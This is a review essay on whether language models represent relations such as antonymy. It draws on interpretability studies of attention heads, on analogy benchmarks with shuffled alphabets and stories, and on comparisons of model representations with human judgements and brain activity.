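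If the concept heads are a backup, the replacement should change little while the function-vector heads still work, but removing the concept heads should do much more damage once the function-vector heads are gone. If the split is an artefact of how the heads were selected, the two rankings should become more similar when researchers patch heads in groups and score them separately for each relation.

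Pinier and colleagues did part of this by removing concept heads, but they didn't record what happened to the function-vector heads. They did measure how removing 130 heads that attend to repeated items in the larger Llama model affected concept heads in later layers. Accuracy fell from 70.5 to 65 per cent, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from the concept heads' outputs every time.

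## Does success with familiar relations carry over to unfamiliar material?

Most antonym tests use common pairs, so a model that has memorized many opposites scores about as well as one that can apply the relation to anything. To tell the two apart, researchers keep a relation fixed and change the material until it is unlikely to resemble anything in the training text. Most of these tests use letters, digits and stories, so they provide only indirect evidence about antonymy. Much of that evidence comes from a dispute that began in 2022.

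### The case for a general ability

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2022) tested whether a model could solve analogies without being trained on them. They gave four kinds of problem to GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and compared its scores with people's.

The first kind of problem was invented so that GPT-3 could not have seen it. Each problem is a grid of three rows and three columns of digits with the last cell empty, and its rules imitate those of Raven's matrices. In an easy problem, every row reads 5, 1, 9. In a harder one, each cell holds several digits that follow separate rules, or one column contains all the digits from the other two. Forty students at the University of California, Los Angeles, attempted one problem of each of 32 types. GPT-3 did better than the students' average in every major category, though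 the best student got everything right. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.88 times the students' when both had to produce the answer, and 6.27 times the students' when both chose from a list. Both did worse on rules in which digits rise or fall than on rules in which digits repeat.

The second kind used letter strings. One string changed in one of six ways, such as replacing the last letter with its successor or removing a repeated letter, and the solver had to apply the same change to another string. The second string could also differ from the first in up to three respects, such as running backwards or having every letter doubled. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times those of 57 students, and its accuracy across 41 types of problem had a correlation of 0.70 with theirs. In some problems, the solver had to apply a change in letters to words. For example, if *abc* becomes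 *abd*, then *cold cool warm* should become *cold cool hot*. GPT-3 did well on these too, though less evenly, and Webb and colleagues concluded that it had an abstract notion of succession that it could transfer from the alphabet to temperature.

The third kind was four-term analogies from four older collections. GPT-3 matched or beat people on one of them, the UCLA Verbal Analogy Test, which includes antonyms and synonyms. It also beat the estimated average of high-school students on SAT questions, but scored slightly below people on another collection.

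The last kind used stories, and people did better on these than GPT-3. But GPT-3 could use one story to solve a problem in another. In a classic problem, a doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue. GPT-3 first suggested injecting a radiation source into the tumour. After reading about a general who splits an army into small groups that reach a fortress by different roads, it suggested several weak rays that meet at the tumour. When the general's story came with two irrelevant ones, GPT-3 missed this solution until the prompt told it to consider the earlier stories. People respond to these changes in much the same way.

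The main strength of this case is its breadth. To produce these results with shortcuts, a model would need a different one for digits, letters, word pairs and stories, and those shortcuts would also have to fail on many of the problems that people find hard.

### Shuffled alphabets and moved blanks

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) reran three of these four tests and got similar scores for GPT-3 on the original letter strings. They then changed the material in ways that should not matter to a solver who understands the relation.

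For letter strings, they stated a fictional alphabet at the start of each problem. In some alphabets, 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters had moved to new places. If *b* and *u* have traded places, for example, the alphabet begins *a, u, c, d, e*, and *aucd* becomes *auce*. Other alphabets consisted of symbols that are not letters. The researchers recruited 263 people online, each of whom solved 14 problems, and gave the same kinds of problem to three OpenAI models. These are the average scores over all the alphabets, including the normal one:

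| Ways in which the second string differs | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| One | 36% | 33% | 18% | 27% |
| Two | 32% | 19% | 13% | 22% |
| Three | 26% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell as the alphabet became stranger and was lowest with symbols. This contrast was weaker on harder problems, partly because people did badly too. With one added difference, people's accuracy also dropped substantially when symbols replaced letters. So the evidence that people can apply a rule to any material is limited to easy rules.

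In one of two changes to the digit grids, Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank from the last cell to a random one. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81 to 48 per cent, while people's rose from 72 to 77 per cent. GPT-4 identified the blank's position every time, so it could process the layout. A plausible explanation for the drop is that the original format puts the answer at the end of the text, where a language model only has to continue the sequence.

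Replacing the digits with symbols hardly changed the scores of GPT-4 (79 per cent) or people (70 per cent). In the letter-string tests, symbols lowered scores more than any other change, but those tests need different relations. The symbol grids left out rules in which digits rise or fall, because the symbols had no order, and kept only rules about which symbols are the same and which occur together. A letter string with an invented alphabet also requires the solver to use an order given only in the prompt.

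Lewis and Mitchell didn't test four-term verbal analogies, because they thought these were easy for language models. They attributed this to the word vectors that the models probably learn to rely on. They therefore didn't challenge the part of the original case that includes antonyms, but their reason for leaving it out gives that part little weight.

### Whether the failures come from counting

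Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* to an earlier version of this critique and to a similar one by Damian Hodel and Jevin West. They argued that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to convert each letter to its position in the list, which requires counting, and that language models are known to count badly. A model could therefore fail the problem even if its analogical reasoning were sound.

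They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It often used code on these problems without being told to, mostly to look up the positions of letters. It performed about as well as the roughly 200 people in a new experiment, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. A second shuffled alphabet gave nearly the same result, which makes it unlikely that GPT-4 had seen the problems in training.

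GPT-4 with code still got only 40 of 60 problems right when the relevant letters were neighbours in the alphabet, and 30 of 60 when they were two places apart. But 23 of its 50 errors followed another rule that fitted the example. If *xklyw* becomes *xylkw*, for instance, the solver can sort the letters by the new alphabet or swap the second and fourth. Such errors made up 46 per cent of GPT-4's total and 39 per cent of people's in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

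GPT-4 with code and GPT-4 without it differed in how much they reasoned as well as in their ability to count. Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, whereas GPT-4 with code usually reasoned at length before answering. The improvement could come from the code, the extra reasoning, or both.

Lewis and Mitchell rejected the premise, arguing that a solver needs only to know what comes next in the list to continue a string in a new alphabet, and can see that without numbering anything. In a direct test they had already run, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time, even for letters that had moved, and the previous letter at least 97 per cent of the time. They also noted that Hofstadter and Mitchell had deliberately kept arithmetic out of the letter-string world.

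The check is good evidence against the claim that counting alone explains the failures. It doesn't show that the model failed to understand the relation, because solving a problem takes several steps. The solver has to find what changed, identify it as a step in the new alphabet, and apply that step elsewhere. GPT-4 had to do all this before writing the first letter of its answer. People had 20 to 30 minutes for 14 problems, or about two minutes each.

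### Children, adults and invented alphabets

*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) used problems simple enough for young children. The study tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults, and four models, each run about as many times as there were adults. The children, adults and models all solved five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, such as "if *ab* changes to *ac*, what does *gh* change to?", then puzzles of the same kind with Greek letters and with a list of keyboard symbols in an arbitrary order.

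| Average score | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children's scores didn't fall. GPT-4o and Llama scored well above them with the Latin alphabet but well below them with symbols, so much of the models' lead with the alphabet must come from their familiarity with it.

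Stevenson and colleagues also tested each rule separately. The models could easily repeat an item in any alphabet, but in the symbol alphabet they often failed to take the previous item or the one two places ahead. When asked directly, Claude 3.5 could name neighbouring items about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its analogy scores fell from one alphabet to the next. Llama's performance fell on both tasks, so no single missing skill explains the results of all four models.

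The models also made a kind of mistake that people never made. Given that *ab* changes to *ac*, they sometimes changed *gh* to *gc*, copying the letter instead of the relation. Literal answers like this one made up between 5 and 21 per cent of each model's responses. They are defensible, as they are in Hofstadter's original problems.

In a smaller retest, Stevenson and colleagues put the symbols in the order of their codes in the standard computer character set. Claude 3.5's score on symbols rose from 40 to 72 per cent and Gemma's from 4 to 36, while GPT-4o's stayed at 60. This suggests that Claude and Gemma relied partly on an order they learned in training, even though the prompt gave them the list of symbols.

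These results have the same limitation as Lewis and Mitchell's. Stevenson and colleagues capped each answer at ten tokens, so the models could not work anything out in writing. The study tested what a model can do immediately, which is informative about its stored abilities but narrower than whether it can generalise.

### "Previous" and "next" inside Llama 3.1

The scores suggest that models handle sameness well in new material but handle order badly. In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 using RSA, the method they had used to find attention heads that respond to antonymy across formats. They presented "previous" and "next" in three ways. One used familiar lists, such as weekdays, months and numbers. In the other two, the model saw a row of words or letters mixed with dots and had to name the item just before or after an asterisk.

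For the verbal concepts (antonymy, category and translation), the best head had a concept score of 0.75, but no head scored above 0.16 for "previous" or "next". In the heads' outputs, prompts about familiar lists resembled one another, as did prompts with words and prompts with letters, but the three types did not group together.

The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, still correctly answered 98 per cent of the questions about familiar lists and 62 per cent of those about asterisks. Evidently it can answer many of these questions without a shared representation of "next". Todd and colleagues' "next item" vector in GPT-J, which led from *Sunday* to *Monday* and from *z* to *a*, is consistent with this, because the model already knew all those lists.

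Opiełka and colleagues then gave the same model letter strings with Lewis and Mitchell's alphabets:

| Letters moved | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 35% | 10% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 15% |

Guessing would succeed about 4 per cent of the time with letters and 10 per cent with symbols. The drop in accuracy is steep, but it starts from a low level and rests on little data. The study used 20 prompts per alphabet, so 35 per cent in the normal alphabet is seven correct answers. It also left out "previous" because the model got almost none of those problems right. The model failed most problems even in the normal alphabet, so unfamiliar material is not its only difficulty.

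The absence of a shared representation is also uncertain. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only linear representations, and a model could encode order in some other form. The contrast with antonymy is still striking, since they applied the same method to both. It is also surprising, because *next* seems simpler than *opposite*. But what comes next depends entirely on the list, whereas text constantly uses the word "opposite" and pairs of opposites in the same way.

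### Heads that track roles instead of words

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues give a detailed account of how a model can apply the relation of sameness to words it has never seen together. They showed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 two complete sequences and the start of a third. All three followed the same rule, either ABA, as in *moon fork moon*, or ABB, as in *moon fork fork*. They picked the words at random from the model's vocabulary and never repeated one across sequences, so remembered associations could not help. The model completed the third sequence correctly 95 per cent of the time.

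They propose that three groups of attention heads do this in order. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" work at the last word of each example. At the second *moon* in *moon fork moon*, such a head finds the matching word earlier in the sequence and copies forward its position, but not the word itself. It therefore writes something like "same as the first item" into the residual stream. In intermediate layers, "symbolic induction heads" at the end of the prompt read these labels from the earlier examples and predict that the next item will also be "same as the first". In late layers, "retrieval heads" look up the first word in the unfinished sequence and make the model produce it.

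The researchers tested this with activation patching. Suppose the model reads a prompt that follows ABA and ends with *tree stone*, so the answer is *tree*. A second prompt contains the same words but follows ABB and ends with *stone tree*, so the answer is again *tree*. If the researchers copy a head's output from the second prompt into the first, and that output carries the word, the model should still answer *tree*. If it carries the role "same as the second item", the model should answer *stone*, which is not the answer to either prompt. They measured the effect as

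s = (f\*[stone] − f\*[tree]) − (f[stone] − f[tree]),

where f is the model's score for a word in the unchanged run and f\* its score in the patched run. A large value of s means that the copied output moved the model towards *stone*.

As the account predicts, copying outputs had this effect in early layers at the last word of each example and in intermediate layers at the end of the prompt. A similar test, which changed the words but kept the rule the same, located the retrieval heads in later layers. The heads also attended to the expected words, more sharply in the second example than in the first. Tests that removed the heads supported the account too. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* reports that small models trained from scratch on this kind of task also develop symbol abstraction heads, but they apply the rule to the new sequence through a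 different mechanism, a kind of rotation.

This is the best evidence that language models can apply a relation independently of the words it relates. It covers sameness, which a head can detect by comparing two words in the prompt. Yang and colleagues suggest that similar heads could represent other relations. A version for antonymy would need to detect that *hot* and *cold* are opposites, which requires knowledge of their meanings. It would also need a different last step, because the answer to an antonym question usually isn't in the prompt to be retrieved.

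### From word meanings to symbols

Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, came closer to the case of antonyms by combining familiar word meanings with arbitrary symbols. In one problem, *square* goes with three capital Cs, *rectangle* with three lowercase Cs, and *circle* with two capital Cs, and the solver has to find what goes with *oval*. The expected answer is two lowercase Cs, because an oval relates to a circle roughly as a rectangle does to a square. The researchers tested seven models and 194 Brown University students, most of them undergraduates.

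GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 405B did not do significantly worse than people on the basic problems, while smaller or older models did much worse. But many of these problems can be solved from the symbols alone, so Musker and colleagues wrote a harder version in which only the words determine the answer. For example, *pants* might go with *H # H*, *glove* with *X # X*, *torso* with *V* and *shirt* with *V # V*. A body part gets a single letter, and the clothing worn on it gets that letter on both sides of #. Given that *head* goes with *M*, the solver must work out that *hat* goes with *M # M*. People and Claude 3 both got about 70 per cent of these right, whereas GPT-4 and Llama got about 35 per cent.

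Changing the presentation revealed further differences. When the researchers rearranged the example lines, people did as well as before and all three models did much worse. When unrelated words replaced the meaningful ones, people's accuracy dropped by about 15 percentage points, because most of them ignored the words and followed the symbols. Claude 3 lost about 50 points and GPT-4 about 60, although both could complete the symbols alone. (Only eight people took that version, so the size of the gap is uncertain.)

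A second experiment required solvers to pick out properties of single words. In one example, a horse was paired with four asterisks, a bee with six exclamation marks and a chicken with two exclamation marks. The number of symbols matched the number of legs, and asterisks marked mammals, so the answer for a human was two asterisks. Claude 3 matched people on all four versions of the task. GPT-4 beat people on a version that combined two properties without numbers, but did badly whenever it had to produce a particular number of symbols. This supports Webb and colleagues' argument that trouble with counting can hide an ability to reason by analogy.

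Trouble with counting doesn't explain why the order of the lines matters, though. Musker and colleagues conclude that the best models can match people on many of these problems but probably solve them differently. The clothes problem is encouraging for antonymy because Claude 3 could use a relation between words, such as the one between a body part and its garment, to construct a pattern it was unlikely to have encountered before.

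### Story analogies

Unlike word pairs, stories can test whether a model can use a system of relations. Webb and colleagues used 18 problems from the set that includes the tale of Karla the hawk. Each problem has an original story and two candidates. The candidates share characters and events, but only one has the same causal structure as the original. GPT-3 chose the right candidate more often than chance when the characters resembled those in the original, but didn't reliably do so when they differed. People did clearly better, and 15 of 54 students made no mistakes.

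GPT-4 did better, but its score depended on the order of the options. In Lewis and Mitchell's test, it chose correctly for all 18 stories when the right answer came first and for 13 when it came second. People scored 78 per cent in either order. Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the right answer often matched the original story sentence by sentence. After they rewrote it to remove this likeness, GPT-4 fell from 86 to 72 per cent and people from 78 to 70. With only 18 stories, the difference between those two drops may be due to chance.

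Inani, Kabra and colleagues, in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, repeated the test 100 times per problem, putting the right story first in half of the runs. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 85 per cent and GPT-4o scored 82 per cent, while the students in Webb and colleagues' study scored 85 per cent. When the models first wrote themselves hints about each problem, their scores rose to 92 and 89 per cent respectively.

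The same study gives a reason to distrust the scores. Inani and colleagues used BERT, a much simpler model from 2018, to convert each story to a vector, then chose the candidate whose vector was closer to the original's. This method was right on 78 per cent of the problems, but it doesn't align causes with causes in Gentner's sense. If it does nearly as well as people, the stories must contain other clues, such as the parallel sentences that Lewis and Mitchell found. The models and people also tended to fail on different stories. Of the four models, each tested with and without hints, only GPT-4o-mini without hints had a pattern of errors that correlated significantly with people's.

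### Reasoning models and ARC-AGI

All of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, but later discussions still rely on their results. A review from May 2026, *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, takes its evidence on letter strings from Lewis and Mitchell's study. Current models usually write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and none of the studies above included a model trained to do that. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately kept to simple prompts, which Webb and colleagues also regarded as the most interesting case. Among the older models, written reasoning may explain part of GPT-4's success with code, but prompting Claude 3 to reason step by step barely improved its scores on Musker and colleagues' problems.

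The ARC-AGI tests are a better guide to what current models can do with unfamiliar material. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), Chollet and colleagues reported a score of 3 per cent for o3, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, which runs the tests. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the result in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

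ARC-AGI-3 goes further by using small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that when the test launched in March, people could solve all the environments, while the leading models scored below 1 per cent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

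These scores refute the general claim that language models can't infer a new rule from a few examples of unfamiliar material. It would now be surprising if the best models still failed on a shuffled alphabet. The scores are much weaker evidence about relations between words, because the relations in a grid puzzle, such as same colour, inside, next to or mirrored, are visible in the grids, and a solver needs no word meanings to find them. Nothing visible in a prompt about *hairy* shows that *bald* is its opposite. The scores also don't show how a model gets its answers. A model that reasons at length could work out a relation afresh for every puzzle without having a reusable internal state for it, such as the concept vectors that Opiełka and colleagues found for antonymy.

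### A test with invented opposites

A decisive test of antonymy would use opposites that no model could have stored. This rules out rare words, and also invented words with ordinary meanings. If a prompt explains that *plim* soup burns the tongue and *dask* soup comes straight from the refrigerator, a model can translate *plim* to *hot*, recall its stored opposite, *cold*, and translate that to *dask*.

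The meanings therefore have to be new. A prompt could describe imaginary stones by their weight. A *brell* stone weighs 40 grams on Monday and 70 on Friday, and an *osk* stone weighs 70 on Monday and 40 on Friday. A *trell* stone goes from 40 to 75, and a *fusk* stone stays at 40. No English adjective names these properties, and the descriptions contain no opposites. The answer for *brell* should be *osk* after five ordinary antonym pairs and *trell* after five synonym pairs. The invented words should appear equally often and in varying order, so that a model can't find the answer from frequency or position. People should solve the same problems for comparison.

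Researchers should run the test twice, once with an immediate answer and once with time to reason. A model that succeeds only with time can work out what an opposite is, but may have no general representation of the relation ready to use. If it also succeeds immediately, the next step would be to extract a vector from ordinary pairs such as *hot* and *cold*, then add it while the model reads the descriptions of the stones followed by *brell*, with no example pairs. If this vector makes *osk* more likely, and a vector from synonym pairs makes *trell* more likely, the model can't be relying on a lookup table, and the internal state it uses for familiar opposites also works for opposites it has just learned.

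Anyone can run the first part on any model. The second part requires access to a model's internal states, so for the strongest models only their developers can do it.

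## Do models organise concepts as people do?

A model could answer the questions about *brell* and *osk* stones correctly and still organise opposites differently from people. As Kang and colleagues note, *hot* and *cold* are a more typical pair of opposites than *hot* and *cool*, and a model that gives the right answers might not make that distinction. A system's representational structure is the pattern of what it treats as alike or different. Opiełka and colleagues begin their 2026 paper by claiming that language models have structures similar to people's, citing three studies published in 2025. Two of these are about objects and scenes. The third, on abstract patterns, is about relations, but only kinds of repetition, such as ABBA.

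### Which object is the odd one out

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, had models choose the odd one out of three objects. The task comes from a long-running project with people. In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), online workers looked at photographs of three objects and picked the one least similar to the other two. The third object affects how people compare the others. Tomato and milk go together when the third object is a table, because both are food, but when it is wine, people may pair the milk with the wine because both are drinks. The human dataset contains 4.7 million judgements of 1,854 objects from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

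Du and colleagues gathered 4.7 million judgements from text-only models and models that also take images, covering less than half a per cent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible sets of three objects. From these they derived a list of 66 numbers for each object that captures which objects the models treat as similar. The lists grouped objects by meaning much as people do, and the researchers could interpret what the individual numbers represented. The lists also matched activity in brain regions that respond selectively to bodies, faces and places. Models that take images agreed with people's choices better than text-only models did, as the Chinese news agency Xinhua (2025) reported.

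Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations resemble people's in key respects but are not identical to them. People don't fully agree with each other on this task. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates from their level of agreement that no model could predict more than about 68 per cent of choices, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The language-model representations it tested fell short of that limit.

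This is good evidence about objects, but it isn't direct evidence about relations. In Gentner's terms, the numbers attached to *tomato* describe attributes. A model could arrange all 1,854 objects as people do without representing that one thing is the opposite, the cause or a part of another.

### Captions and brain scans

Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, compared model vectors with brain activity. Eight people each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes in a brain scanner, over 30 to 40 sessions, and reported whether they had seen each one before. Other people had written five captions for every photograph. The researchers gave only these captions to MPNet, a transformer trained to represent whole sentences, and averaged the five vectors it produced for each photograph.

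Photographs with similar caption vectors produced similar activity across much of the higher visual cortex. A linear formula predicted brain activity from the vectors with an accuracy close to the level of agreement between participants. The researchers could also use a person's scan to pick a fitting description from 3.1 million captions.

Doerig and colleagues then tested which information in the captions mattered. Vectors made from lists of the objects in a photograph matched brain activity less well than vectors from full captions, as did vectors from the verbs alone and averages of vectors for the separate words. Vectors from the nouns alone also did worse, except in early visual cortex. The researchers conclude that the match depends on the model's ability to combine information from the whole caption.

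Captions often describe who is doing what, but the match with the brain hardly depends on word order. When the researchers scrambled the captions' words, the new vectors had an average correlation of 0.91 with the originals and matched the brain about as well. They suggest that MPNet can recover the meaning of a simple caption from its words in any order. This is plausible for a car on a dirt road, but "a dog chases a man" and "a man chases a dog" contain the same words, so the match can't show that the model represents relations such as who chases whom.

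*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* supports the more modest reading. Across the language models studied, the match with the brain was already present at the first layer, and its size there had a correlation of 0.97 with the level it later reached. The researchers conclude that much of the match reflects shallow word content, closer to an unordered collection of concepts than to sentence structure.

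In one of Doerig and colleagues' controls, vectors from the captions' adjectives alone matched brain activity very poorly. The researchers reasonably attribute this to adjectives carrying little information in these captions. But adjectives are also the word class with the most antonym pairs, so the study provides almost no evidence about opposites.

### Patterns in rows of icons

Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, gave people and models the same abstract problems. Each problem was a row of eight icons that followed one of eight patterns, and the solver chose the missing last icon from four options. In the pattern ABBACDDC, for example, the last icon has to match the fifth. Twenty-five people took part, in sessions of 80 problems, while the researchers tracked their eyes and recorded their brains' electrical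 activity with scalp electrodes (EEG). Eight open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters received the problems with words in place of icons.

People averaged 83 per cent, and the three largest models scored between 75 and 82 per cent. All eight models together averaged 41 per cent, so the other five must have averaged about 18 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

For each model, the researchers chose the layer that best separated the eight patterns, without using the EEG data. They then used RSA to compare that layer's states with the EEG signals, which gave a correlation across the 28 pairs of patterns. Their main hypothesis concerned electrodes at the front of the head, because earlier work linked the frontal cortex to finding abstract rules. They used EEG from the moments when people's eyes settled on an icon, with EEG from around each person's response and from rest before each problem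 as controls.

| Frontal EEG | Models and the average of all people | Models and one person at a time | One person and the other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| While looking at the icons | 0.609 | 0.188 | 0.238 |
| Around the response | 0.162 | 0.050 | −0.007 |
| At rest | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.037 |

To test whether the 0.609 could be luck, the researchers relabelled the eight patterns in the EEG data in all 40,320 possible ways. Only about 1 per cent of these gave a match at least as good. The match with individuals is much weaker, partly because one person's signals are noisy and only loosely resemble other people's. The models therefore match something people have in common, which is a small part of any one person's signal.

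The match doesn't seem to depend on solving the problems. Averaged over the whole scalp, all eight models had correlations between 0.356 and 0.500, including those that did worse than guessing, and the two most accurate models were not the closest match. Internal states that distinguish ABBA from ABAB may help a model find the answer, but evidently they aren't enough.

Part of the match could come from something simpler than the abstract pattern. The patterns contain between two and five different icons. A system that only counted the different icons would treat five of the 28 pairs of patterns as identical, but Pinier and colleagues report that some pairs with equal counts did contribute to the match. They acknowledge that they can't rule out visual complexity as an explanation. How long people looked at the icons also varied with the pattern, and this variation partly tracked the EEG.

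Even if the result holds up, it concerns only sameness, which, unlike opposition, doesn't depend on what the items mean.

### Judging relations between words

Kang and colleagues compared how similar the function vectors for different relations are with how similar people judge those relations to be. Their fine-tuned vectors agreed with people better than the originals did. Some of that gain may have come from the word pairs used in the fine-tuning, so the original vectors better show how the model normally arranges relations.

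Opposites should be tested separately from other relations. In a 2017 experiment by Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, differences between word vectors failed to capture contrasts, and an average over many relations could hide the same failure in a language model.

Comparing people's answers with models' answers is less informative for opposites, because the two nearly always agree. In Liu and colleagues' data, people and models differed most on relations such as the one between a time and something associated with it, where many answers are equally good.

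Agreement may also come from association, which is how young children often solve analogies. Given dog:kennel::bird:?, a child who thinks only of what goes with birds might say *worm*, while an adult who works out the relation says *nest*. In *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* (2023), Stevenson and colleagues compared models with children aged 7 to 12. According to Donvito and Lieto's summary in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models* (2026), the models were about as accurate as the children, but largely by choosing a word close in meaning to the third term rather than by mapping the relation.

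This makes the models less like an ideal reasoner, but not necessarily less like people. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) found that adults' answers to open-ended analogies also depend heavily on similarity to the third term. The models don't resemble children on every task, though. In the later letter-string experiment by Stevenson and colleagues, the models did much worse with unfamiliar symbols, but the children did not.

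Antonym tests can rarely detect when a solver is relying on word association, because a word's closest associate is often its opposite, as with *hot* and *cold*. Better queries would use words with a strong associate that is not the opposite. After several pairs of opposites, a solver who uses the relation should answer *summer* for *winter*, while one who relies on association might answer *snow*. Researchers could then check whether models make such errors on the same items as children of a particular age.

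### What a similarity score can hide

A model's internal states can correlate highly with brain activity because both respond strongly to simple features of the stimuli, even if they have nothing else in common. Pinier and colleagues cite earlier work showing that features such as word frequency and sentence length can inflate these correlations. They used abstract problems, where such features matter less, but the number of different icons could have a similar effect. Every type of problem has features like these, so each study has to measure the obvious ones and check whether the correlation remains after controlling for them.

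A more basic worry is that models learn from text that people wrote. If people often write about tomatoes as food, a model that learns from their writing will group tomatoes with food. The connection is even closer in Doerig and colleagues' study, which used a version of MPNet fine-tuned to give similar vectors to different captions of the same picture. The fine-tuning data included the image collection from which the study's photographs came, and people had written the captions.

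*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) found that people judge the similarity of scenes in much the same way from photographs as from captions, and that both sets of judgements align with much the same visual areas of the brain. MPNet may therefore match the brain partly because what people write about a scene matches what they see in it.

Doerig and colleagues regard this as part of the explanation rather than a flaw. They suggest that language models capture regularities of the world through text, in ways that correspond to what the senses pick up. That answer is fair if the claim is only that models have a human-like structure, because people also learn many of their concepts from other people's words. It is weaker if the claim is that models and people arrived at the same structure independently.

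Even a genuine match in structure doesn't show that models and people use the same process. RSA compares only similarities, so if a lookup table of opposites and a program that works them out from the meanings of the words both treat all pairs of opposites as alike, RSA can't distinguish them. Pinier and colleagues say that their findings don't establish a shared reasoning mechanism.

Different measures of how closely models resemble people also disagree. In Pinier and colleagues' data, Phi-4 solved only 32 per cent of the problems but tended to do worse on the same patterns as people did (a correlation of 0.78). Llama 3.3, one of the most accurate models, had a correlation of only 0.42. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on sets of three words. Even small models' internal vectors could match people's similarity judgements as well as people match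 one another, but only the largest models' answers matched people as well as their internal vectors did. A small model can therefore contain a human-like structure that it doesn't use when it answers.

*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated how people and a language model organise concepts, using three tasks: listing features, choosing among three items, and rating pairs. The model's feature lists accounted for 78 to 89 per cent of the variation in the distances between concepts estimated from people, and its choices among three items for 69 to 82 per cent. The paper still concluded that the model lacked a coherent structure, because its results depended more on the task than people's did. The models of 2023 were far weaker than current ones, so the finding may no longer hold, but the test is still a good one.

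Psychologists also infer people's mental processes from answers, response times and coarse recordings, as defenders of these comparisons could point out. But researchers can change a model's internal states and see what happens, which they can rarely do with a person. Claims about a model's processes can therefore meet a higher standard.

### Ranking models by cognitive plausibility

Donvito and Lieto tried to measure how closely a system's mechanisms resemble those of a mind, rather than only whether it produces the same results. An aeroplane and a bird, for example, both fly, but by different mechanisms. Their framework, the Minimal Cognitive Grid, scores a system from 0 to 1 on three criteria.

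The mechanism score measures how many of six requirements from psychological theories a system meets. Four come from structure mapping: one-to-one mapping, parallel connectivity, systematicity, and drawing new inferences. Two come from a theory of metaphor in which "my job is a jail" places the job in a category of confining things. Systematicity and forming the category count for 0.3 each, and the other four requirements count for 0.1 each. The generality score measures the range of a system's abilities, and the performance score measures how closely its accuracy and errors match people's. The mechanism score makes up half of the total, and the other two make up a quarter each.

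| System | Mechanism | Generality | Performance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogSketch | 0.606 | 0.125 | 0.923 | 0.565 |
| SME | 0.606 | 0.063 | 0.923 | 0.549 |
| MET-CL, a logic-based program that generates metaphors | 0.407 | 0.125 | 0.714 | 0.413 |
| Language models | 0.109 | 0.500 | 0.578 | 0.324 |

Donvito and Lieto tried four ways of weighting the scores, and the ranking stayed fairly stable. CogSketch and SME came first in all four, and language models overtook MET-CL in only one.

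The ranking makes its assumptions clear, but it gives little independent evidence about how people think. SME's designers built it to follow Gentner's theory, so it does well on a score that rewards following that theory. None of the requirements come from Hofstadter and Mitchell, and Copycat isn't in the ranking. If people's concepts slip as Copycat's do, a system could meet every requirement and still be unlike a person.

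Some of the language models' low scores also rest on thin evidence. Donvito and Lieto gave the models no credit for systematicity, although they describe that question as open. With that credit, the models' total would rise from 0.32 to about 0.47 under the same formulas, above MET-CL but below SME. They based these judgements mainly on the models' general design and their answers in experiments. Evidence about attention heads, such as those that track an item's role in a pattern, is closer to what the mechanism score is meant to measure.

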